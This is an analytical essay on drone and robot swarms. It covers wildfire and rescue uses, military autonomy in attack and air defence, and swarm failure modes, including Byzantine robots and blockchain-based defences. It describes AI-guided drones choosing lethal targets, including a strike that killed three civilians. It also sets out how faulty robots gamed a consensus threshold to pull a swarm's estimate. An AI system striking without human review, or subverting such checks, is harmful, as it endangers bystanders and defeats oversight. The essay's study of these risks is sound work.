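| Dryad Networks, a German company | 170 solar-powered gas sensors | One drone confirmed the location and another dropped the suppressant | $800,000 |
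| AURA Foresight, a British and Australian team | Cameras on raised platforms | A drone checked for decoys, then software coordinated a fleet of others | $500,000 |

The detection results were less impressive than the awards suggest. Mouallem writes that Anduril missed its first two fires and had less than two hours left when it decided to try a third. According to EcoPortal's headline, the systems distinguished real fires from decoys in under 10 minutes. But Dryad Networks' *Dryad榮獲國際XPRIZE野火獎（XPRIZE Wildfire Award）自動野火偵測與滅火獎* (2026) says that its sensor network detected and confirmed a fire within 12 minutes, while ignoring every decoy. Dryad would probably have mentioned beating the 10-minute limit if it had done so. If detection took more than 10 minutes, the attempt would have failed however well the drones were coordinated.

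Distance is also a problem. Suppose detection takes four minutes, the drop takes one, and a drone flies at 20 metres per second. It can cover 6 km in the remaining five minutes, so one base serves a circle of about 113 km². Covering 1,000 km² would take at least nine bases, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap. If a person spent 30 seconds checking the thermal image before each launch, the range would shrink to 5.4 km and the minimum would rise to 11 bases. Human approval would therefore be possible with more bases, and fewer extra bases would be needed if the drone took off while the person was checking.

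Using small drones to detect and put out fires meets some of the suitability tests. A false alarm usually wastes only one load of suppressant, and another drone can take over if the first one fails. But a missed fire may be impossible to stop later, because small drones can put out only small fires. Local information helps the drones detect fires, but choosing the nearest available drone requires data about the whole fleet.

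Coordination at Nenana was mostly centralized. Anduril's software combined all the sensor data and assigned the drones, and AURA Foresight's software managed its own fleet. Dryad's sensors relayed messages to one another, so they stayed connected without a mobile phone network, but its drones worked in sequence, with one confirming the fire and the next attacking it. Dryad plans pilot projects in 2027 and aims to sell the system in 2028.

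Firefighters have been more closely involved in British trials. Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service is a partner in AURA Foresight, according to University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska*. University of Sheffield's *Tackling wildfires with AI and swarms of UAVs* describes a semi-final in Lancashire, where the team demonstrated Sheffield's fire-detection software, which works with a drone swarm. An earlier trial, reported in I-Connect007's *University Researchers Help Develop AI-Powered Drones to Prevent Wildfires*, comes closer to a swarm in the strict sense because its drones were meant to coordinate among themselves to drop retardant, monitor the fire and return to base. Fire and rescue teams would supervise them.

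### Rescue and triage

Drones that search for survivors can divide an area among themselves, and if one misses a corner, another can search it later. Triage, which means deciding whom to help first when there aren't enough rescuers, is harder to leave to them because someone may die before anyone can correct a wrong decision.

STEADFAST, a Dutch research project, is developing and testing ways for people and drone swarms to work together in military and rescue operations. Its main aims are to give operators a better picture of the situation, improve their displays and adjust the swarm's autonomy to their mental workload. The system would estimate workload from measurements such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and the swarm would take over more of the work when an operator was overloaded.

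In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of the project's ethical problems, Longo (2026) accepts that a swarm can search, map and detect hazards by itself, but wants people to decide rescue priorities, acceptable risks to rescuers, uses that affect privacy, and exceptional cases. Longo also wants operators to be able to see why the swarm's autonomy has changed and to override the change, because they may otherwise rely too much on the swarm or lose track of what it is doing.

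The sensors are a more immediate obstacle to triage by swarm. Longo cites a study in which drones estimated people's heart rates with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and got no usable result from a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt, skin tone and anything that blocked the view affected the results. An error of that size could turn a pulse of 110 into a reading of 124, which would put someone on the wrong side of a threshold of 120. Among 60 casualties, a one-third failure rate would leave 20 without a reading.

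A swarm could make such gaps worse. If drones follow a response-threshold rule and treat alarming readings as demand, they will gather around the people they can measure. Someone under a blanket or a collapsed wall may produce no signal and so attract no drones. Longo warns more generally that only people visible to the system might come to be eligible for rescue. One remedy would be to send another drone or a person when a reading is missing.

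Average accuracy can hide these problems, so Longo recommends counting missed people, unusable readings and cases in which the system reverses two people's priorities. Most experiments so far used healthy volunteers, simulated injuries or small samples. Some found that operators stayed more engaged and followed ethical rules better when the system advised them or took on delegated tasks than when it performed triage autonomously. Who should be held responsible for a triage error is a separate question.

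Longo also worries that software for finding vulnerable people could be used for surveillance or for choosing military targets. This is a particular concern for STEADFAST because it serves both rescuers and soldiers. Longo supports "ethical hard stops" that would keep a triage system from quietly being put to such uses.

### Where a swarm was needed

| Task | Time budget | Where the decisions are made | What it needs |
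|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping grid frequency stable | Seconds | In each generator or battery, with central correction later | Decentralised control, already in routine use |
| Blocking floods of traffic | Often under a minute | In each server, with shared patterns | Decentralised control, already in routine use |
| Stopping intruders | From under a minute to about an hour | In a central service | Automation |
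| Avoiding satellite collisions | Hours to days | On the satellite, using forecasts from the ground | Automation |
| Choosing measurements in orbit | About a minute in the example | Among the satellites | A swarm if links to a central computer are unreliable; still a prototype |
| Putting out new wildfires | 10 minutes in the XPRIZE test | Mostly in central software | Automation; still a prototype |
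| Triage by drone | Minutes for the most urgent injuries | With people, assisted by software | Better sensors and human decisions; still a prototype |

The case for decentralised control is strongest in power grids and in defence against traffic floods. A central grid computer would have to collect measurements and send out orders within about a second, over links that might fail in the same storm as the power lines. Each unit can get the information it needs without those links by measuring the local frequency. In a traffic flood, sending all the packets to one place for inspection would only concentrate the attack there.

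Wildfire drones could need a swarm if smoke, hills or burned radio masts kept cutting them off from their base. At Nenana, though, the teams mainly struggled to find the fires and put them out in time, and decentralised control would not have solved either problem.

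## Military uses in attack and air defence

Armies have stronger reasons than most users to let machines act by themselves. Smoke or a hill may cut a firefighting drone off from its base by chance, but in war an enemy cuts communication links deliberately and tries to strike before anyone can respond. Armies also have stronger reasons than most users to keep machines under human supervision, because a machine's mistake can kill.

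### The argument from the speed of combat

Sensors and software can find a target and assign a weapon to it faster than a person can follow. Some argue that an army that waits for human approval will lose to an enemy that does not, so both will eventually have to let machines decide.

Makers of drone software and some defence analysts make this case most openly. In *NATO Drones* (2026), Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, argue that crews who manage each drone separately are too slow for modern war. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande predict that human operators won't be able to keep up with the data or the pace of decisions. Gerald Mako is more worried than enthusiastic. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), he expects commanders to start treating removing human operators as a practical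 necessity and rivals to automate in response, which could escalate fighting by accident.

The argument depends on four premises:

- The human decision takes up a large share of the time between finding a target and hitting it.
- A response that comes later by that amount is much less useful.
- Nobody could have made the decision in advance.
- The machine chooses well enough that its mistakes cost less than the delay.

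Removing the human operator may save little time, however fast the software is. If a drone flies for 20 minutes to reach its target and the operator takes 10 seconds to approve the strike, the approval takes up less than 1% of the attack's duration.

Human review causes more delay when software proposes targets in bulk. If a program suggests a target every five seconds and an officer needs a minute to check each one, 11 out of 12 go unchecked. Whether that is a loss depends on the fourth premise. If many of the suggestions are bad, the officer's checks are useful even though they are slow.

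### Defence against incoming weapons

In air defence, the attacker determines how long the defender has to respond, and can shorten that time by flying faster or sending more weapons at once. An anti-ship missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers its last 1.5 km in five seconds. Since about 1980, US warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at such missiles by itself. The crew makes the decision beforehand, by switching on the automatic mode. Such short response times are a reason to automate the defence but not to use a swarm, because each gun has its own radar and computer and doesn't need to coordinate with others.

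Most of the weapons Russia sends against Ukrainian cities are much slower. Bondar and Mande report about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles for October 2025. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 50 metres per second, so it takes more than half an hour to cover 100 km. Even if 600 arrived over a ten-hour night, crews across the country would together face an average of one a minute. But the drones arrive in clusters, and a crew that faces several at once may have very little time for each.

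Defenders can also run short of interceptors, not just time to make decisions. Veselov (2026), in *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins*, explains that Russia mixes strike drones with decoys to overload detection and use up interceptors. Faster approval would not help a crew that has run out of them. But he adds that Russia's newer jet-powered models leave less time to react, which strengthens the case for automating at least part of the response.

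Developers of interceptor drones differ on how much to leave to people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian manufacturer, is building a battery of 64 interceptors that need a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Against a dense raid, a single operator would have to approve interceptions in groups. The Swedish company Nordic Air Defence has gone further with the K100XR, a half-kilogram interceptor that works on its own by default, with an optional radio link. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* reports the company's statement that the system detected and engaged target drones in front of journalists.

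Radio silence makes coordination harder. If 20 interceptors each picked one of 20 incoming drones at random, about seven drones would have no pursuer, while others would have two or three. A ground radar could assign the targets before launch. The interceptors could also bid for targets, but then they would have to transmit.

Mistakes usually do less harm in air defence than in attack, because most targets carry nobody. An interceptor that hits a decoy wastes money, but one that hits a crewed aircraft can kill. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Both batteries had human crews, but a person with only moments to overrule a machine may not catch its error.

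### Attack, where there is usually time

An attacker normally chooses when to strike. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that it had hidden deep inside Russia. Veselov writes that the preparation took 18 months and that the drones did not act as a swarm. The operation worked because of its planning, and giving a person ten more seconds to think about each drone would have made little difference.

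A person can study stationary targets, such as buildings and parked aircraft, for days, but has less time when a target is about to disappear. If a rocket launcher leaves cover for 90 seconds and the nearest drone needs 60 seconds to reach it, 30 seconds remain for a decision. That is little time, but an operator who is already watching could decide within it.

Saving labour is often a better reason than speed for automating attacks. Bondar and Mande estimate that hitting a target with one small drone takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone involved, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Five simultaneous strikes would need 15 to 30 people. The defence publisher Janes quotes a speaker at a British company's demonstration who wanted one operator to supervise many systems to create the "mass required for conventional warfare". Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone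 Swarming System In Trials* reports that Thales has begun flight trials with a similar aim.

This is another case of the fan-out problem, which group commands do much to solve. With them, one person can direct many drones without letting any of them choose whom to attack.

### What people and machines decided in 2026

InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), published in Ukrainian, describes a Bloomberg reporter's visit to a farm in Maryland, where the US company Auterion attacked a working British tank from the Cold War. Five quadcopters took off and formed a V. An operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone, marked five spots on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked on to a different spot, and hit the tank one after another with chalk bombs. They would have followed the tank if it had moved. The drones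 did some difficult steering, but the operator had chosen every spot they aimed at.

Auterion used live explosives in January, when one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets in Florida, according to Auterion (2026). The targets were inflatable tanks. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that a human commander currently checks every target the AI finds. He added that the technology can already work without this check, and that whether to use it that way is a political decision in which the company won't interfere.

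A Swedish test in the same month left more decisions to the machine. A small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout software flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, points out that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. People also set the other limits and pressed the button to start. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a pilot stood by with a continuous connection but did not intervene. The software chose the target, but somebody could have stopped it, and the test involved only one drone.

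The evidence for Shield AI's test in Oklahoma is weaker. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) repeats a news agency's summary of another site's report on the US company's announcement. The company's Hivemind software coordinated a V-BAT, which takes off vertically and can circle for hours, with several Hornets, which are fast strike drones from another manufacturer. The V-BAT carried a radio relay that connected the Hornets to the ground station. The aircraft started with a general plan, then changed their routes and reassigned tasks as they received new information in flight, without human intervention.

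If the description is accurate, this is real coordination. But the report omits how many aircraft flew, whether they hit anything, and whether the new information came from the drones' own sensors or from people on the ground. Losing the V-BAT relay might also cut the Hornets off from the ground station.

Two other tests involved a person in the final step. Citing The Telegraph, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) reports that eight quadcopters in Wales, two of them scouting ahead, found and tracked targets, then waited for a human go-ahead. In California, an uncrewed US Air Force jet located a simulated target and fired a real missile under human supervision, according to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026).

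On 6 July, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting. Investigators found cameras and cheap Nvidia computers in drones of this type, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone had learned to recognise propane tanks but failed to get round a nearby building.

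This account comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. The reporters saw the computers in two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

| Case | What people decided | What the machines decided | Coordination between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion, Maryland | The target, the aim points and the moment of attack | How to steer over the last 200 metres | Formation flight, then a separate aim point for each drone |
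| British companies, Wales | Whether to strike | Which targets to propose | Yes, with scouts and followers |
| Shield AI, Oklahoma | The general plan, and possibly the updates | Routes and the division of tasks | Yes, by the company's account |
| US Air Force, California | Supervised the launch | How to find and target a simulated threat | None, as only one aircraft took part |
| Scaleout, Sweden | The area, the limits and the start | Which vehicle to attack | None, as only one drone took part |
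| Russian drone, Zaporizhzhia | The petrol station | The exact target | No sign of any |

In these cases, no drones both coordinated with each other and decided by themselves to strike. The drones in Wales and Oklahoma coordinated, but a person made the final decision in Wales, and nobody has reported a strike in Oklahoma. The Swedish drone and the silent drones at Zaporizhzhia were unsupervised, but on this evidence they were not swarms, because the Swedish drone operated alone and those at Zaporizhzhia could not have exchanged radio messages.

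### Why jamming favours autonomy

The petrol station attacked at Zaporizhzhia was a fixed target, so there was no need to rush, and a pilot with a video link could have chosen the aim point. The drone was most likely built without an antenna so that defenders would have no control link to jam.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, so that the drone can't pick out its operator's signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If an operator is 10 km from a drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km away, the noise at the drone is 10² = 100 times as strong as the operator's signal. As the drone approaches a defended target, it gets closer to the jammer and farther from its operator, so the link tends to fail just when the decision to strike is due.

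Bondar and Mande call the link to a human operator the shared weakness of today's uncrewed systems. The British Army gives the same reason for its interest in AI. Its *Strength in swarms* states that the war in Ukraine has shown enemies are good at blocking signals between drones and pilots, and that AI-powered swarms can help get around this.

Jamming is also one of the better arguments for decentralised control. In the example, a neighbouring drone 50 metres away would be 20 times closer than the jammer, so its signal would arrive 400 times as strong as the jammer's if both used the same power. Real jammers are often more powerful than drone transmitters, but drones that stay close together can keep communicating long after they have lost contact with their operator.

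People can still choose the targets under these conditions. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect. A relay aircraft such as the V-BAT can bring the signal closer. A person can also mark the target while the link still works and let the drone follow it after that, as in Maryland. Meduza reports that machine vision has so far been used on a large scale only to follow targets that a person has already marked.

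A drone has to pick its own target only if the link fails before anyone has seen a target and its owner still wants it to attack. The owner could instead have it turn back. That would waste some missions, which an army has to weigh against the people the drone might hit by mistake. If the drone carries on after jamming cuts the link, nobody can call off the attack when a school bus drives into view.

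### What is known about swarms in Ukraine

Veselov considers "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war. Russia's mass raids are mostly salvos, in which each drone follows an assigned route. There is no public evidence that Shaheds exchange targets or reorganise an attack after losses. Some decoys may relay radio signals, which would be a step towards such coordination.

Ukraine has used something closer to a swarm, on a much smaller scale. With software from the US-based company Swarmer, an operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide scouting and strike roles, react to losses and adjust their routes. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. The paper cites a report in The Wall Street Journal (2025) in which a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times and that a human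 decided on lethal force. Veselov mentions groups of three, eight and at most 25 drones, and judges that neither country has achieved true swarm warfare at scale.

The makers report far higher numbers. Swarmer says it has completed more than 100,000 combat missions. Fink and Westlake write, more vaguely, that its software has "supported" that many since April 2024. Neither says how many of the missions involved more than one drone. Over about 30 months, 100,000 missions would average roughly 3,300 a month, while Bondar and Mande put Ukraine's total use at hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If each mission used one drone, Swarmer's software flew on perhaps 1–2% of those drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls these swarms "a battlefield staple", which seems premature.

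Auterion's Meier told Bloomberg that drones with the company's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, several hundred of them with software that helps identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment. Even if the figure is right, it does not count swarm attacks, because the drones flew singly.

Ukraine has officially confirmed a more modest use. In November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) reported that one battalion had doubled its cargo deliveries within a month by flying drones in groups. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that keep the drones apart. The drones fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes over each one for the final minutes. The ministry doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion made before. Because the routes are planned centrally,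 the drones are more a supervised fleet than a swarm.

In many strikes, a person handles the flight until software takes over at the end, because jamming is worst there. This is the reverse of the cargo flights, where a person handles only the end.

Kokhanovskyy, who is also developing the 64-interceptor battery, says that in a mid-2024 test near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten quadcopters cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed two Russian soldiers. Their instructions were to destroy everything they encountered. If his account is true, people died because of a machine's decision two years before the strike on Zaporizhzhia. But Kokhanovskyy builds such drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on them, and the government has not confirmed his claim. It is also unclear from the published summaries whether the ten drones coordinated or attacked separately.

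Ukraine says it bans fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has spoken of Ukrainian tests in Crimea with AI systems that select targets independently.

Experts have trouble describing consistently how autonomous the systems now in the field are. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia is closest, but later in the same paper they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both claims can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something less than autonomy from start to finish, such as a drone that picks its own target at a location people have chosen.

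### The planned US command

On 30 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the command. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operating capability. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

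The command doesn't exist yet, and creating it requires legislation. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress does not act.

The United States' stated reasons are mostly about buying and adapting equipment, although the name suggests that it has accepted the speed argument. Hegseth said Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The mission in the memo is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying things that cost more than the drones do. Neither passage includes a call to remove people from decisions to strike.

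Funding could matter more than the wording. An existing Pentagon group for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and Bondar and Mande put the fiscal 2027 budget request at roughly $54 billion. Buying drones on that scale would itself create pressure to use fewer people per drone.

### How much to delegate

Delegating the decision to fire makes most sense in the last seconds of air defence, when the incoming weapon has nobody on board and the airspace is closed to other traffic. If a person decides too late, the weapon gets through. People can still choose where and when the system may fire, and at what kinds of object.

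The best case for autonomy in attack is narrower. A drone that loses its link near the target will come down somewhere, and software that keeps it aimed at the spot its operator marked may well make it less likely to hit a bystander. Some experts go further and argue that AI weapons without human involvement are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes such weapons.

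Bondar and Mande also argue that Russia learns from every engagement, so an army that waits indefinitely falls behind. This is a good reason to experiment, which they propose doing in training areas. It is a weaker reason to skip the human check in combat, because an army can learn how well its software chooses targets by recording the choices and having people review them.

In June, the Pentagon tested something similar in a trial for its Swarm Forge competition, in which drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. An official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert. Human commanders refused the targets; without their review, a faster system would only have reached the wrong trucks sooner.

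More training images might fix the problem with the pickups, but not the harder problem of judging whether to attack an object once it has been recognised. At Zaporizhzhia, a drone that steered perfectly would have hit propane tanks at a petrol station, and more people might have died. People had sent it there, so human involvement did not protect anyone at that stage. An operator with a working video link could at least have seen who was standing nearby and turned the drone away, though a Russian operator might not have done so.

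## How unsupervised swarms fail

A swarm can tolerate a unit that breaks by itself and then does nothing, because no unit is essential. If one search drone crashes, another can cover its ground, and there is no central computer to lose. Engineers often call swarms robust for this reason, though Winfield and Nembrini note in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers assert this robustness more often than they back it with evidence. Units that keep working badly, or that all go wrong together, cause far more trouble than units that stop.

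### Broken robots that hold back the rest

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested ten small wheeled robots that had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it or another robot stood in the way, but not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which moved the group towards the beacon. The group needed at least five robots to move this way.

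The experimenters then disabled robots. A robot that lost all power was just an obstacle, and the others went round it. A robot whose motors failed while its signals kept working was much worse, because the others still treated it as a member of the group and tried to stay close to it.

| Failure | Average time for the rest to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a point where a robot might have failed) | 328 s |
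| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Adding robots makes this worse. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, a larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so the time to get clear grows in proportion to the number of robots, from 879 seconds with 10 to 3,516 with 40. There are also more robots that can break. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a swarm of 10 will average 0.3 further breakdowns (10 × 879 / 28,800) while it gets clear of the first, and a swarm of 40 will average 4.9.

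Bjerknes and Winfield estimated from their trials that the swarm could cope with the failure of up to 10% of its robots, or four out of 40. Its calculated reliability was therefore about 0.9 with 20 robots and 0.5 with 40. If the robots ran for 24 hours between failures, the swarm could grow to 70 robots before its reliability fell to 0.9.

Only the ten-robot results were measured. The model assumes that every breakdown is of the worst kind, and the eight-hour figure comes from a study of other robots. The model also applies only to tasks that need teamwork. Robots that each clean their own patch of floor don't hold one another back, so extra robots are spare capacity in that case.

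Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that robots need a way to detect and isolate failed neighbours, much as an immune system does. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes a swarm that deals with gradual wear before it causes a breakdown. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for a failure.

### Faults that many units share

Suppose each of 20 drones has a 5% chance of failing during a mission, and the failures are independent. The chance that more than half of them fail is:

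sum, for *k* from 11 to 20, of C(20, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000000005

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 drones fail. The result is about 5 in 10 billion, which looks like a strong argument for swarms.

Now suppose the drones also run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a fault that disables them all. The chance of losing more than half rises to at least 1 in 100, nearly 20 million times higher. Better motors or another 20 drones with the same software would not bring it below 1 in 100. The software fault is a common-cause fault, a single defect or event that affects many units at once. Swarms are especially exposed to such faults because units similar enough to replace one another usually have the same weaknesses.

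Using different software on different drones helps less than one might expect. If two teams each write a version for ten drones, and each version has its own 1% chance of a disabling fault, the chance of losing more than half of the 20 drones is still about 1 in 124, because a fault in one version takes out ten drones and there is a 40% chance that at least one of the other ten fails by itself. Four versions reduce the chance to about 1 in 4,000, but this means paying for the software four times, and all four versions may still depend on the same satellite signals. According to the operator, a change in the radio environment was enough to bring down 89 drones at the Sydney show.

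Robotaxis are another recent example, although they are a supervised fleet and not a swarm. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark and others stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo paused its service. One car waiting for help at a dark light is a nuisance, but the outage put many cars in that situation at the same time.

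An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, suggests that the cars may have requested more remote help than the staff could handle. Stalled cars were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. Human help was probably planned for scattered problems, but when cars fail from a common cause, they all need help at once.

### How an early error spreads

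Feedback that helps a swarm settle on one choice can also lock in a mistake, as it did for the Argentine ants that kept using the longer branch of a bridge. Suppose 100 robots are choosing between two landing sites, and each has a 70% chance of correctly sensing which is better. They report in turn, and every robot hears the earlier reports. A robot reports its own reading unless one site is already ahead by two or more reports, in which case it reports that site.

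The first two reports are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they disagree, the count is level and the contest starts again. The chance that the wrong site gets ahead first is therefore:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%

Once every robot copies the others, their reports contain no new information. An observer who sees almost 100 robots agree might take this as overwhelming evidence, although the agreement could rest on only two readings. If all 100 reported independently and the swarm followed the majority, the chance of a wrong choice would be less than 1 in 10,000.

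Copying is fast because the swarm needs only a few readings before all the robots can head for the same site. When time is short, that speed may be worth a 15.5% risk. But adding more robots does not lower the risk, because the later ones never contribute their own readings.

### When the network splits

A swarm can also split into groups that make conflicting decisions. Suppose 12 drones share a rule to fly east at 40 metres and west at 60. A ridge separates them into two groups, and one group swaps the levels to keep its eastbound drones above a crane. Within each group, every drone follows the same rule. But when the groups meet again, one group's eastbound drones fly at the same height as the other's westbound drones.

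One safeguard is to let a group change the rules only if it contains more than half of the original swarm. If the twelve drones split into groups of seven and five, the seven can make changes and the five have to keep the old levels, even if the crane is in their way. If the groups have six each, neither can change anything. Losses make a deadlock more likely. After two drones have crashed, a group of six out of the remaining ten still can't make changes. The threshold stays at seven because the drones can't distinguish a crashed drone from one that is out of range.

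Designers therefore have to choose between a swarm that sometimes makes conflicting decisions and one that sometimes makes none. In a search, conflicting decisions may only mean that two drones cover the same field. When a decision could cause a collision or an attack, doing nothing is usually safer, unless waiting is itself dangerous, as it is for a drone whose battery is too low to wait for a majority to agree.

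### How many false reports a swarm can survive

Computer scientists call a unit Byzantine if it doesn't behave as it should, whether through a fault or on purpose. The other units often can't tell which. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Swarm Oracle* that a robot with a dirty sensor may send the same wrong data as one that is trying to mislead the group.

*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that one stubborn unit can pull a group that uses the basic consensus rule arbitrarily far from where it started.

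Agreement can survive a limited number of bad units, *f*, under two conditions, which *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) sets out:

- *f* must be less than one third of all units.
- *f* must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of units whose removal would cut the network in two.

The first condition matters when a unit can send different messages to different neighbours. Suppose a red, a blue and a green drone have to agree on whether to turn back. Red receives "turn back" from blue, but green reports receiving "carry on" from blue. Either blue sent two different messages or green is passing on a false one, and red can't tell which. With a fourth drone, the group can outvote one bad unit. The second condition ensures that most of the separate routes between any two units contain no bad units.

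| Network of 100 units | Limit from the number of units | Limit from connectivity | Bad units it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit linked to its six nearest | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| All linked to each other | 33 | 49 | 33 |

A swarm of 100 units with short-range radios might survive only two bad ones, even if all the rest are good. The methods behind these limits also require every unit to know the layout of the whole network and do a lot of computing.

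A simpler method needs only local information. Each unit ignores up to *f* of the highest values above its own and up to *f* of the lowest below it, then averages the rest with its own value. If *f* is 1, a drone at 30 metres that receives altitudes of 20, 28, 33 and 500 ignores 20 and 500, and moves to about 30.3 metres, the average of 28, 30 and 33. The false 500 has no effect, but the drone also ignores the genuine 20.

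This filter needs a better-connected network. For any two separate groups of units, at least one group must contain a unit with 2*f* + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. If the network meets this condition and no good unit has more than *f* bad neighbours, the good units will agree on a value within the range of their own starting values.

If a swarm has too few links, the filter can split it even when it contains no bad units. The survey gives an example with two groups. Suppose each group has ten drones, and each drone is linked to every other drone in its group and to one drone in the other group. One group is at 20 metres and the other at 40. Every drone receives one value that differs from its own and discards it as suspicious. The groups therefore stay at 20 and 40 metres for ever, whereas a plain average would have brought them together.

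Drones change neighbours as they move, so a network that meets the condition now may not meet it a minute later. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) explains that checking the condition takes a lot of computing, and proposes a quicker test based on how many neighbours each good unit has. No filter can detect a unit that lies plausibly about its starting value and then follows every rule.

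### Defences tested on real robots

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tried to make robots lose digital tokens for false reports. Their 24 small robots drove at random over black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage of white, which was 25. Up to nine of them always reported zero. A robot had to deposit tokens to make a report. The robots kept a shared, tamper-proof record called a blockchain, which included a program that compared each report with the group's estimate. A robot earned tokens if its report was close enough and got nothing if it was not, so the robots that always reported zero eventually had too few tokens to report.

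With nine bad robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. In tests with swarms of different sizes, where a quarter of the robots were bad, it was less than 2.1 points, compared with more than 6.5 for a plain average of all the readings. With the defence, the swarm took longer to reach agreement as the number of bad robots rose. In one simulated run, two honest robots sent poor readings early on and earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the run.

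A robot that always reports zero is easy to catch, and Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter robots could get round their program. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) showed how in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. The program accepted any report within 10 percentage points of the group's average, so the bad robots in one simulation reported about 9 points below it. Each accepted report lowered the average, which allowed the next one to be lower still. In another simulation, half of the first eight robots were bad and pulled the estimate towards zero. When honest robots joined later and reported about 25%, the program rejected them as outliers.

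Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote to expel suspects instead. Each robot applies its own test, so there is no public threshold to exploit, and any robot named on at least half of the lists of suspects has to leave. In the hardest simulations, bad robots joined a healthy swarm of 12 at intervals, and two more arrived for every robot expelled. When newcomers had to supply ten valid estimates before they could vote, bad robots rose to up to 80% of the swarm but fell below a third after the arrivals stopped. They reached 100% when only one valid estimate was required, and the swarm did not recover.

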